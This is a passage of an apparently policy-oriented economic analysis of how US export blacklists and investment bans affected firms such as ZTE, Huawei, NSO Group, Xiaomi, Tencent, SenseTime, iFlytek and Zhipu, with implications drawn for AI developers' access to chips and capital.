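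The ban starts on the day of the order, but the harm starts when the firm runs out of parts. It then shrinks once the firm finds a substitute, though the substitute is usually worse or dearer. Suppose a firm would lose profit of m a month with no parts, holds enough stock for S months, needs R months to find a substitute, and afterwards still loses a share q of its old profit. If the ban lasts B months, longer than the search, and the stock runs out before the search succeeds, the firm loses

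m × (R − S) + q × m × (B − R)

If m is $100 million and q is 0.3, a firm with six months of stock that faces a two-year search and a three-year ban loses $1.8 billion while its plants stand idle and $360 million afterwards. A firm with two years of stock loses only the $360 million, plus the cost of buying and storing the parts. If the government lifts the ban after six months, the firm with six months of stock loses almost nothing.

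Threatening a supply ban is awkward for a government because it gives the target a reason to stockpile. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that blacklisted Chinese firms built up inventories when their suppliers could still apply for licences case by case, probably because the firms expected stricter rules. An AI developer can also stockpile its own chips, which last for years, but it cannot store rented computing power.

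### ZTE: a total ban and a quick surrender

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea and lying about it. It also accepted a seven-year denial order, which the Commerce Department suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the agreement. A year later the department concluded that ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined senior employees over the affair (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018). It activated the order on 15 April 2018, leaving ZTE almost no time to prepare.

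The ban cut ZTE off from Qualcomm's chips and Google's Android operating system, as PubKGroup's *U.S. Lifts ZTE Sanctions* describes. Press estimates at the time put the American share of the components in its equipment at only 25% to 30%, but a phone can't work without its processor. In early May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that it had ceased its major operating activities (RCR Wireless' *Commerce Department confirms terms of ZTE deal*).

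President Trump then told the Commerce Department on Twitter to find a way to get ZTE running again, and a settlement followed in early June, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, on top of $892 million it had already paid, and put another $400 million in escrow against future violations. It also replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to keep compliance officers inside the company who answered to the American government, and the department could reimpose the ban at any time in that period, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The department lifted the ban in mid-July, after 89 days.

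ZTE's revenue fell by 21% in 2018, from 108.8 billion yuan to 85.5 billion, and a profit of 4.6 billion yuan turned into a loss of 7 billion. The fine explains about 6.6 billion yuan of that swing from profit to loss. The remaining 5 billion or so, around $750 million, is a crude estimate of what the 89-day stoppage cost, because it assumes ZTE would otherwise have matched its 2017 profit. At that rate, the shutdown cost ZTE as much as the new fine about every four months. With no substitute in sight and almost seven years of the ban left, the company would probably have collapsed long before the ban ended, so nearly any demand that let it survive was worth accepting.

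### Huawei: delay, collapse and recovery

The United States added Huawei, ZTE's much larger Chinese rival, to the Entity List in May 2019. According to Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) in *Technological Decoupling?*, Google could no longer provide its services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei turned to its own operating system. Losing Google's apps mattered a great deal to buyers outside China but very little to buyers in China, where those services were already unavailable.

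The listing at first left a large gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made them, could keep delivering because the American rules of the time did not cover them. Huawei stocked up, and its inventories grew from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to about 167 billion a year later. The Commerce Department did not extend the foreign direct product rule to such chips until May and August 2020. TSMC's deliveries stopped in mid-September, 16 months after the listing.

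The table shows the course of the whole episode in billions of yuan, from Huawei's annual reports. Huawei (2026) gives the latest year.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 59.3 | 101.5 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 | 131.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 | 141.9 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 | 142.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 | 161.5 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 | 164.7 |
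| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 | 179.7 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 | 192.3 |

Huawei's revenue grew by 24% between 2018 and 2020 before falling by 29% in 2021, and someone judging the blacklist at the end of 2020 might have missed its effect. Huawei's 2022 profit is a better guide to what it could earn at the low point than its record 2021 profit, much of which came from selling businesses.

Most of the damage was to Huawei's phone business. In the spring of 2020, Huawei had briefly shipped more phones than any other company. Sales at its consumer division, which also makes laptops and watches, then fell from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021. Some of the lost sales went with Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020 to a group of buyers that included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Honor could buy American parts again once it no longer belonged to Huawei.

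By then commentators had described Huawei as "crippled", "kneecapped" and "decimated", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the history of export controls. In August 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chip maker that is also on the Entity List. Huawei's consumer sales recovered to 339 billion yuan in 2024, still 30% below the peak. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) described the company as "thriving".

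SMIC made the chip with foreign machines already in China. Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, keep producing chips for years if someone can service them, whereas a stockpile of chips shrinks with every phone sold. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that China's several hundred machines of an older type can print millions of high-end chip dies in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI processors. Fedasiuk and Torres want Washington to tighten the rules on selling and servicing such machines, so they have a reason to stress what the machines can do. Still, Huawei's products make it hard to argue that the ban kept the company out of advanced chips altogether.

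Descriptions of Huawei as "crippled" or "thriving" both compare it with its own past. If its revenue had stayed at the 2020 level, it would have taken in about 730 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more over the next five years. If revenue had grown 5% a year from 2019, far below its earlier pace, it would have reached about 1,150 billion yuan in 2025. Actual revenue was 23% below that, and the gap would be 42% with growth of 10%. It is uncertain what Huawei would have earned without the blacklisting, and the plausible range is probably wider than these scenarios, since many Western governments were turning against its network equipment for their own reasons.

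The recovery also came mostly from China, which accounted for 70% of revenue in 2025 (Quartr's *H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026)), up from about 52% in 2018. Sales elsewhere therefore fell by around a quarter, from about 349 billion yuan to about 264 billion, while sales in China grew by two thirds.

Replacing suppliers was also expensive. Huawei spent 14% of its revenue on research and development in 2018 and 21.8% in 2025. Had the share stayed at 14%, it would have spent about 68 billion yuan less in 2025, as much as its net profit that year. Some of the extra research surely went into cars, cloud services and other things Huawei would have pursued anyway, but a good part of it paid for designing around parts that it used to buy. A firm whose investors expected dividends could not have kept this up for seven years, but Huawei's employees own its shares, so it had no such investors.

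### NSO Group: a supply ban that hit lenders and buyers

The Commerce Department added NSO Group, the Israeli company behind Pegasus, to the Entity List in November 2021 for supplying foreign governments with spyware (BIS's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021)). Pegasus gives its operator control of a target's phone, and governments used it against journalists and dissidents, among others. NSO was less vulnerable to losing suppliers than a manufacturer that needs parts, because it relied mainly on programmers and knowledge of flaws in phone software, both of which it could still find in Israel. It also needed American computers and software, but the damage that came to light was financial.

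NSO owed lenders roughly $500 million, and within weeks of the listing Moody's, a credit rating agency, warned that the company might default. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris negotiated to buy NSO's technology, reportedly with the support of some US intelligence officials (The Times of Israel's *US intelligence officials backed contractor’s purchase of scandal-ridden NSO*). The sale could have rescued NSO. But a White House official said that a purchase would "not automatically remove" NSO from the list and would trigger an intensive review, according to Gizmodo, and L3Harris ended the talks (The New Arab's *US defence firm ends talks to buy Israeli NSO spyware*).

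In 2023 the lenders took over the shares, and Omri Lavie, one of the founders, emerged as the owner. In October 2025 a group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought control for a reported sum in the tens of millions of dollars. A 2019 buyout had valued the company at about $1 billion.

The Entity List was only one cause of that collapse. WhatsApp and Apple were suing the company, Moody's had lowered its rating before the listing, and in the month of the listing Israel cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The clearest effect of the listing itself was to scare off the one buyer with both the money and a use for the product. When the target is in debt, a supply ban can therefore do the most damage by driving away buyers and lenders, who can react at once, while a shortage of parts takes months to have an effect.

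### What studies of many firms found

Three famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Researchers have larger samples from Russia, where Western governments blacklisted hundreds of companies after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Most of those sanctions froze assets or restricted borrowing, so they limited access to capital as well as supplies.

Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, compared 545 sanctioned firms with about 78,000 others in the same countries and industries from 2012 to 2016. Relative to the others, the average sanctioned firm lost about a quarter of its revenue, half of its assets and a third of its staff, and was three percentage points more likely to close. Comparing firms within the same industry helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of the oil price crash in the same period. The sanctioned firms had on average 65 times the revenue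 of the others, which weakens the comparison, but Ahn (2022), in *The Sword and the Shield*, reports that the findings held after allowing for size.

Ahn and Ludema then separated out the 40 targets that appeared on the Russian state's lists of strategically important companies. On average, sanctions did not reduce these firms' revenue, and the firms lost about half as large a share of their assets as other targets did. The state had given such firms contracts, loan guarantees and capital. Ahn estimated the direct harm from sanctions at $95 billion, by his own account a naive extrapolation, and estimated that the state absorbed a further $77 billion. Firms in industries that relied on Western services such as finance and technology suffered much more. When such services made up one percentage point more of an industry's inputs, the effect on revenue was four times as large.

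Nigmatulina's *Sanctions and misallocation* (2022) found nearly the opposite in data on more than 600,000 Russian firms between 2014 and 2020. Sanctioned firms gained 21% in revenue and 35% in capital relative to the others, which Nigmatulina also attributes to state protection. The longer period probably explains part of the disagreement. In a talk summarised in RIETI's *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn said that the impact was very large in 2014, smaller in 2015 and gone by 2016, so each added year of data gives less weight to the early losses and more to the state's help.

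Comparing sanctioned firms with their rivals can show a gain even when no firm is better off. Suppose a sanctioned firm's sales fall by 5%, while its rivals' sales fall by 20% because banks are lending to the sanctioned firm instead of to them. The comparison would show a 19% gain for the sanctioned firm. Russian firms outside the blacklist did face tighter credit, so part of the 21% gain that Nigmatulina found may be harm to other firms. Either way, the sanctions put little pressure on the firms they targeted.

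The evidence on blacklisted Chinese firms is just as divided. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that the Entity List spurred research, and *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a similar effect. But Cao and colleagues found less innovation, and Hayakawa and Yang found no change in research spending. Albertson and colleagues studied the firms' finances.

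| Study | Blacklisted firms | Compared with | Effect of the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 Chinese firms, public and private, 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries, weighted by similarity | Revenue −58%, staff −33%, assets −36%; no clear effect on solvency |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 Chinese firms that file patents, 2006–2021 | Firms in the same sector with a similar patent record | Patents −9.9%; −14.0% when adjusted for quality |
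| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT firms, 2015–2022 | Matched firms off the list | Research spending unchanged, assets lower, output per worker higher |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers with traded shares | Similar manufacturers off the list | Research intensity +16.58% in the next year |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies with traded shares, 2017–2022 | Other such companies | More patent applications and research spending |

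Firm size may explain why a revenue loss of 58% seems out of line with Huawei's experience. The average firm in that sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan before its listing, a thousandth of Huawei's, and a firm that size cannot design its own chips. Albertson and colleagues suggest that listed firms may sell worse products without American parts, lose customers who see the listing as a warning, or fail to fill their orders. The data don't show how much each of these contributes. The loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure includes only firms listed before 2020.

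Two flaws in the data bias the 58% figure in opposite directions. The sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after their listing, so it omits any that failed sooner and understates the loss. But a blacklisted firm can also move its business to a new company that is not on the list. Its accounts would then show a collapse in revenue that its owners never suffered, which overstates the loss. Honor's sale was a real change of owner, but it shows how quickly a business can get its suppliers back under another name.

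Studies disagree about research partly because some measure research intensity, which is research spending divided by the size of the firm, usually its sales or assets. If a firm spends the same amount on research while its size shrinks by 14%, its intensity rises by about 16.6%, the increase in the table. Hayakawa and Yang make this point about earlier studies, because they found that assets fell while research spending did not change. Shrinking firm size does not explain the increase in patents that Zhang and colleagues found.

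The kind of firm in the sample probably explains more of that difference. Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from Chinese firms that had worked with American inventors before they were blacklisted. Firms without such partners filed more patents than before. The leading innovators in each industry also lost less. Publicly traded companies are among China's larger firms, and many are partly state-owned, so a sample of them may contain more firms that could replace American knowledge and had public money to do it. Patent counts are also a weak measure of whether a firm has replaced a part it can no longer buy.

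Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on productivity. Hayakawa and Yang found that output per worker gradually rose. The averages from Albertson and colleagues, with revenue down by 58% and staff down by only 33%, imply that sales per worker fell by more than a third. The samples differ, and small firms may be keeping workers they hope to need again. Until someone reconciles the two results, it is safer to say that a supply ban makes firms smaller than that it raises or lowers their efficiency.

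Investors, at least, expect Chinese suppliers to replace American ones. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* that the shares of blacklisted firms' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48% more than expected from the market's movements in the weeks around a listing. The blacklisted firms' American suppliers lost value.

### Why ZTE gave in and Huawei did not

ZTE depended on a single country for parts it could not replace. Huawei was less exposed in 2019 because it designed its own phone processors and had them made in Taiwan. In September 2020, the new rule gave the United States control over what Taiwan's chip plants could make for Huawei. Huawei then also depended on one country for parts it could not replace, and its phone business collapsed much as ZTE's had.

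By then Huawei had used its 16 months to stockpile chips, and its network equipment business, which needs far fewer chips than phones do, kept running on that stock. ZTE had less than four weeks before it stopped work. Neither company could find a substitute quickly, but S in the formula was years for Huawei and weeks for ZTE.

China's government wanted both companies to survive, but state money could not help ZTE in May 2018, because no one could sell it the chips at any price. State support helped Huawei far more, because Huawei had time to build factories with it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers and so has an interest in the matter, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state support for a network of chip plants. Hayakawa and Yang found the same pattern on a smaller scale, since the firms under the strictest licensing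 policy received the most extra subsidy. A government can afford this for a few companies, but it seems doubtful that it would do the same for the hundreds of small firms on the Entity List, and their average losses suggest that it has not.

Huawei's refusal to concede may be weaker evidence of its strength than these differences imply. ZTE was told it could get parts again if it paid a fine, replaced its managers and accepted American monitors. No one offered Huawei such terms. Trump suggested in May 2019 that the company might become part of a trade deal, but the Commerce Department never published conditions for removing it from the list, so Huawei had no clear way to end the ban by giving in.

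An American frontier AI developer is in a different position from either company, because export rules do not cover chip sales to an American company at home. Washington could cut off its supplies only by pressuring the chip makers and cloud companies that serve it. The developers most at risk of being cut off as ZTE was are those outside both the United States and China that train on American chips. A single decision in Washington could end their supplies, and even with generous funding from their own governments, they could not buy chips of the same quality elsewhere.

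## Losing investors: share prices, fundraising and blacklisted Chinese AI developers

The Entity List restricts only goods and technology, yet it deterred the only buyer that could have rescued NSO. Other American lists have restricted investors directly. In November 2020 President Trump forbade Americans to trade the shares and bonds of any company the Pentagon named a "Communist Chinese military company", and in January 2021 he gave Americans who already held them a year from the company's blacklisting to sell. President Biden moved the ban to a separate Treasury list in June 2021. The Pentagon's current list, under Section 1260H, carries no investment ban, but investors remember that the older one did.

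A trading ban forces American holders to sell, and the share price falls until it attracts enough buyers elsewhere. If index publishers such as FTSE Russell and MSCI then drop the share, funds that copy their indexes have to sell it too, including European and Asian funds that the ban doesn't bind. The ban takes no money from the company at first, but the lower price means the company must later issue more shares to raise the same amount or to pay its staff the same value in shares.

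The harm to a blacklisted company depends on how much money it needs to raise. If a company worth V raises K by selling new shares, the new investors own K / (V + K) of it. In an invented example, a ban cuts share prices by 20% only because there are fewer buyers. A phone maker worth $100 billion before the ban that raises $1 billion has to sell 1.2% of the company instead of 1.0%. An AI developer worth $60 billion before the ban that raises $20 billion has to sell 29% instead of 25%. The AI developer's existing owners lose about 6% of the stake they would otherwise have kept, while the phone maker's lose about 0.25%.

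### Xiaomi, January to June 2021

The best-documented case is a phone maker. The Pentagon added Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone seller, to its list on 14 January 2021, six days before Trump left office, and gave no reasons. The table shows Xiaomi's share price in Hong Kong, using prices from TechNode's *Xiaomi shares plunge after US investment ban* (2021), RoboForex's *Xiaomi on US Blacklist* (2021), Lv (2021), in *Xiaomi Shares Pop After US Judge Lifts Trade Ban*, and IG's *Are Xiaomi’s shares set to climb further* (2021). Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

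| Date (2021) | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Record high | HK$35.30 |
| 14 January | Last close before the news | HK$32.65 |
| 15 January | First trading day after the listing | HK$29.30 (−10.3%) |
| 16 February | Day before Xiaomi asked for an injunction | about HK$29.55 |
| 12 March | Last close before news of the injunction | about HK$22.75 |
| 15 March | First trading day after the injunction | HK$24.35 (+7%) |
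| 16 March | Early afternoon | HK$26.10 (+7.2%) |

The Hong Kong market barely moved on 15 January, so nearly all of the 10.3% fall in Xiaomi's share price was a reaction to the blacklisting. The fall cut the company's market value by roughly $10 billion. Xiaomi's dollar bonds also fell, and the extra interest investors demanded on them over safe bonds rose by as much as 0.4 percentage points, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Shares Tumble After U.S. Puts It on Military Blacklist* (2021).

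Higher fundraising costs can't explain a loss of that size. Xiaomi told the court that about $1.5 billion of its 2020 financing, a third of the total, had come from American markets. If it had borrowed that amount elsewhere at an interest rate 0.4 percentage points higher, it would have paid an extra $6 million a year. Even a rate five points higher would have added only $75 million a year.

Investors were probably more afraid of what might come next. An analyst at the research firm IDC said at the time that investors would wonder whether Xiaomi would soon lose its suppliers, as Huawei had. The share prices of Xiaomi's own suppliers also suggest this fear. Shares in FIH Mobile, which helps assemble Xiaomi's phones, fell by as much as 14% that day, although a ban on trading Xiaomi's shares would hurt an assembler only if Xiaomi went on to make fewer phones.

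A month after the blacklisting, Xiaomi's shares were still 9.5% below their previous price, while those of similar companies had risen. The 9.5% figure comes from Xiaomi's evidence, which the judge accepted in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Over the next four weeks the shares fell by a further 23%, and the broker Citic Securities put the total fall since the blacklisting at 30%. But Hong Kong's technology shares fell steeply as a group from mid-February, so much of the second fall had nothing to do with the blacklisting.

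FTSE Russell announced in early March that it would remove Xiaomi from its indexes. Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs said they would stop trading the Xiaomi warrants they had issued, which are contracts that let investors bet on the share price. Xiaomi also reported that a large European customer had pulled out of a planned partnership, that two others had said they would concentrate on different brands, and that its company secretary had resigned because he could no longer be paid in shares.

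Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation and the ban on 12 March, 57 days after the listing and three days before Americans would have had to stop buying. The Pentagon's case was a two-page memo that relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company was investing in 5G and AI, and its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received a state award for entrepreneurs. More than 500 people had won the same award, including the heads of a chilli sauce maker and a baby formula company. Contreras also held that Xiaomi's losses were irreparable, partly because the government's legal immunity meant the company could never recover them in damages.

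News of the injunction reached Hong Kong on a Monday. By early afternoon on Tuesday, Xiaomi's shares had gained about HK$3.35, the same amount they had lost on the first day after the blacklisting. The match is partly luck. A HK$10 billion share buyback that Xiaomi had announced the previous Thursday may also have helped, though the shares had already risen 4% on that news before the ruling. Still, the two moves suggest that the blacklisting itself cost shareholders a little over 10% of their shares' value, and that the injunction restored most or all of it.

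The Pentagon, by then under Biden, agreed in May to drop the case. Xiaomi's shares rose by about another 6% but were still down more than 20% for the year (Caixin Global, *Xiaomi in Talks to Stay Off U.S. Defense Department Blacklist*, 2021). The court formally struck out the designation later that month (Xu, *Xiaomi Has Securities Ban Lifted by US Court*, 2021). FTSE Russell restored half of the shares to its indexes on 7 June and the other half on 21 June, according to Reuters (2021).

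Xiaomi's case therefore shows how much a threatened investment ban can hurt a firm, since the ban never took effect. *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021) contrasts Xiaomi with China's three big state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, which were on the same list and did lose their American listings. China Telecom and China Mobile soon sold new shares in Shanghai, each raising more than 45 billion yuan (about $7 billion). For companies of that size with the backing of the Chinese state, losing a New York listing meant little more than changing stock exchanges.

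### Tencent and the Section 1260H list

On 6 January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and also trains its own AI models, to the Section 1260H list. Mukherjee's *Tencent makes largest share buyback in 20 years after US blacklisting* reports that the shares closed 7.3% lower in Hong Kong the next day and fell another 2.7% the day after. The Hang Seng index lost 1.2% on the first day, much of it because of Tencent. Tencent's first-day abnormal return was therefore between −6% and −7%, a loss of roughly $30 billion in market value.

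The fall in Tencent's shares was large for a list with almost no legal force over investors. *Tencent announces a large buyback after addition to Pentagon list* reported that Barclays analysts had noted the list had "no direct legal ramifications for US investors". Tencent said its listing would not affect its business. Xiaomi's shares had fallen only slightly more than Tencent's, although Xiaomi's listing came with a ban on American ownership.

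Investors may have been pricing in the risk of a future investment ban. If they believed that a full ban would cut Tencent's value by 25%, a 6.5% fall means that the blacklisting raised their estimate of the ban's likelihood by 26 percentage points. Other holders may have over-complied, selling to avoid awkward questions from their own clients. Sellers who feared a ban would come back once it failed to arrive, but over-compliant ones would stay away for as long as Tencent was on the list.

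By mid-February Tencent was trading above its pre-listing price, but only because the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had set off a rally in Chinese technology shares. Tencent's shares might have risen further without the listing, so the later price doesn't show whether the listing hurt them.

Tencent also had support that a young AI developer would lack. It bought back 3.93 million of its own shares on the first day and 4.05 million on the second, spending about $193 million on the second day (Qin (2025), *Tencent Accelerates Buyback as Stock Falls*). Mainland Chinese investors bought HK$14 billion (about $1.8 billion) more of its shares than they sold on the first day (Longport (2025), *Tencent plummeted 7%, South African major shareholder "fled" a day in advance*), roughly nine times what the company itself spent that day. Foreign holders had fewer ways to limit their losses.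 Shares in Naspers, a South African company whose value rests largely on its stake in Tencent, fell by 11% (Daily Maverick, 2025).

In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list from 134 companies to 188, adding Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models. This time share prices moved little. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Alibaba closed 1.43% lower the next day and Baidu 0.52% higher. The five newly listed companies whose prices Liu gives fell by an average of 1%, on a day when the wider market was weak.

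Investors' response to the June announcement does not show that the list had become harmless, because little of the announcement was news to them. The Pentagon had published an almost identical version on 13 February and then withdrawn it, as DLA Piper (2026) describes, so investors had already had nearly four months to sell. They had also seen little happen to Tencent in its 17 months on the list.

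Being on the Pentagon's list at first mostly damaged a firm's reputation, but Congress has since added penalties, including a ban on Pentagon contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for listed firms (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026)). A law passed with the 2026 defence budget also requires the president to report to Congress every two years on whether any listed company qualifies for the Treasury's investment ban (Cleary Trade Watch, *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026)). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, welcomed the June update as a warning to Wall Street as well as Beijing (FDD, *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026)). Alibaba called its listing baseless and sued within weeks (Dang, *Alibaba sues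 Pentagon over China military blacklist* (2026)).

The list includes only some of the companies that build China's best models. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, along with two smaller makers of facial recognition software, CloudWalk and Yitu. It omits DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, iFlytek and Zhipu. To be listed, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States, which probably excludes some developers that sell mainly in China. Zhipu and iFlytek, however, are on a different blacklist, the Entity List.

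### SenseTime and iFlytek after the Entity List

The Commerce Department added SenseTime, known for facial recognition, and iFlytek, known for speech recognition, to the Entity List in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Both have since moved into large language models, so they offer the longest record of AI developers operating under a blacklist.

SenseTime then also lost American investors. The Treasury put it under the investment ban on 10 December 2021, just before it was due to price its Hong Kong share offering. SenseTime postponed the offering, relaunched it ten days later without American buyers and raised about $740 million, close to what it had planned. Chinese investors, many of them state-backed, agreed in advance to buy about two thirds of the shares.

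The immediate cost to SenseTime was small. It sold 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of its planned range. Selling at the top of the range, HK$3.99, would have raised another HK$210 million, or about $27 million. The shares closed 7% higher on their first day, at the end of December.

SenseTime later found it harder to attract buyers. On 30 June 2022, when early investors were first allowed to sell, the shares lost almost half their value. In June 2024 SenseTime sold 1.67 billion new shares at HK$1.20 to raise about HK$2 billion, which would have taken only about 520 million shares at the flotation price. The ban may have contributed to the fall in the share price by removing a large group of potential buyers. But SenseTime was also losing billions of yuan a year and its sales had been falling, which would have depressed the shares anyway.

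The two companies' revenues, in billions of yuan, come from their annual reports.

| Year | SenseTime | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.85 | 7.92 |
| 2019 (Entity List, October) | 3.03 | 10.08 |
| 2020 | 3.45 | 13.02 |
| 2021 (SenseTime's investment ban, December) | 4.70 | 18.31 |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 18.82 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 19.65 |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 23.34 |

The Entity List seems to have had little effect on SenseTime's or iFlytek's sales for two years. Between 2019 and 2021, SenseTime's sales grew by 55% and iFlytek's by 82%. Both firms sold mostly software, mostly in China, to customers who had no reason to fear Washington. SenseTime's revenue fell by more than a quarter in the two years after 2021. Despite the timing, this was due more to falling sales of monitoring systems to Chinese cities than to the investment ban. Those sales roughly halved in 2022, and that drop was larger than the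 fall in the company's total revenue.

iFlytek's growth slowed abruptly to 3% in 2022 and 4% in 2023, and its net profit fell from about 1.56 billion yuan in 2021 to 0.56 billion in 2024. China's weak economy and the cost of developing large models both played a part. So, perhaps, did a change in the rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department applied a strict version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese companies already on the Entity List, including SenseTime and iFlytek. That cut them off from advanced foreign-made chips, and iFlytek turned to Huawei for the chips to train its models. In the same month, however, the department restricted advanced chips for all of China, so the before-and-after comparison mixes a penalty on the named firms with one that fell on their rivals too.

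### Zhipu: a blacklisted developer goes public

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is the closest Chinese counterpart to a company like Anthropic. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and it does little besides train and sell large models. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and its affiliates on the Entity List in January 2025, after alleging that it worked with China's military. Applications for licences to supply it face a presumption of denial, according to Digital Policy Alert's *BIS adopts amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations* (2025). Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

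Its sales so far support that. Revenue in the first half of 2025, immediately after it was blacklisted, was 191 million yuan, more than four times the 45 million of a year earlier. The company still lost 2.36 billion yuan in those six months. Of the 1.6 billion it spent on research, 1.15 billion, or six times its revenue, went on computing (Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026)). With losses this large, it depended far more on investors than on customers, and a blacklist that scared investors away could have closed it within a year or two.

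Blacklisting did not deter state-backed investors from funding Zhipu. In the ten weeks or so that followed, investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan between them, more than five times the company's 2024 revenue. Zhipu then tried to float its shares in Shanghai, but switched to Hong Kong after hearing nothing back from the Chinese securities regulator, so the delay originated in Beijing.

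Zhipu's flotation on 8 January 2026 raised about HK$4.35 billion, or $558 million. Investors had committed about $387 million of that, roughly 70%, before the sale opened (Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* (2025)), much the same share as for SenseTime. Zhipu offered no shares to American investors. The Entity List does not forbid Americans to buy them, but since January 2025 separate Treasury rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers, whether or not they are on any list.

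About 70% of the proceeds were to pay for research. At the early 2025 rate of spending, that would last about ten months, so Zhipu would soon have to raise more money from investors.

MiniMax, a rival that was on neither the Entity List nor the Section 1260H list, floated in Hong Kong the same week as Zhipu and raised $619 million (The Edge Singapore). Its shares more than doubled on the first day, while Zhipu's rose by 12.4% (Lv, 2026, *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*). Blacklisting could explain part of the gap, but so could the companies' different businesses, and two companies are too few to separate these causes. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad from consumer apps, whereas Zhipu sold mainly to Chinese institutions.

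Any discount did not last. Later in 2026 Zhipu's shares stood 1,717% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $119 billion, and it planned to sell more (Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026)). Raising $1 billion would have required selling about 13% of the company at the offer price, but less than 1% at the later price. The later price surely owed a lot to enthusiasm for AI and could fall as fast as it rose, but investors clearly did not see the Entity List as a threat to the firm's survival.

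Domestic investors replaced foreign ones in each of these cases, in most cases with the Chinese state's encouragement. City governments wanted AI companies in their districts, and state funds bought large stakes in public offerings that Americans could not join. An American blacklisting may even make a company more attractive to these investors, because it suggests that Washington takes the company's technology seriously. A developer blacklisted by its own government could expect much less of this help, because its domestic investors would have to answer to the same officials.

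### What the listing adds to the chip controls

Every Chinese developer has trouble buying the best chips. American rules require a licence to send chips above certain computing performance limits to China, whoever the buyer is. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains how these rules also cover chips made outside the United States. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax face the same rules as Zhipu. The effect of blacklisting Zhipu is therefore the gap between it and a similar Chinese developer that is not blacklisted. The gap between Zhipu and an American developer is much wider because it also includes the effect of the chip rules.

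Suppose, using invented numbers, that on the same budget an American company could obtain 100 units of computing power, a Chinese company that isn't blacklisted 60, and Zhipu 50. The country-wide controls would then account for 40 of Zhipu's 50 missing units and the blacklisting for 10. Nobody outside these companies knows the true numbers. Zhipu has grown alongside rivals that aren't blacklisted, which suggests that its blacklisting accounts for the smaller part, but Zhipu also had more state money than most to make up the difference.

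The gap between listed and unlisted Chinese developers depends on American policy towards China as a whole. When the Commerce Department listed Zhipu, unlisted developers could still buy Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay under export limits, but Zhipu no longer could. In April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which put every Chinese developer in nearly the same position. The US government then relaxed its policy, and in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China. A company whose licence applications face a presumption of denial is unlikely to be approved.

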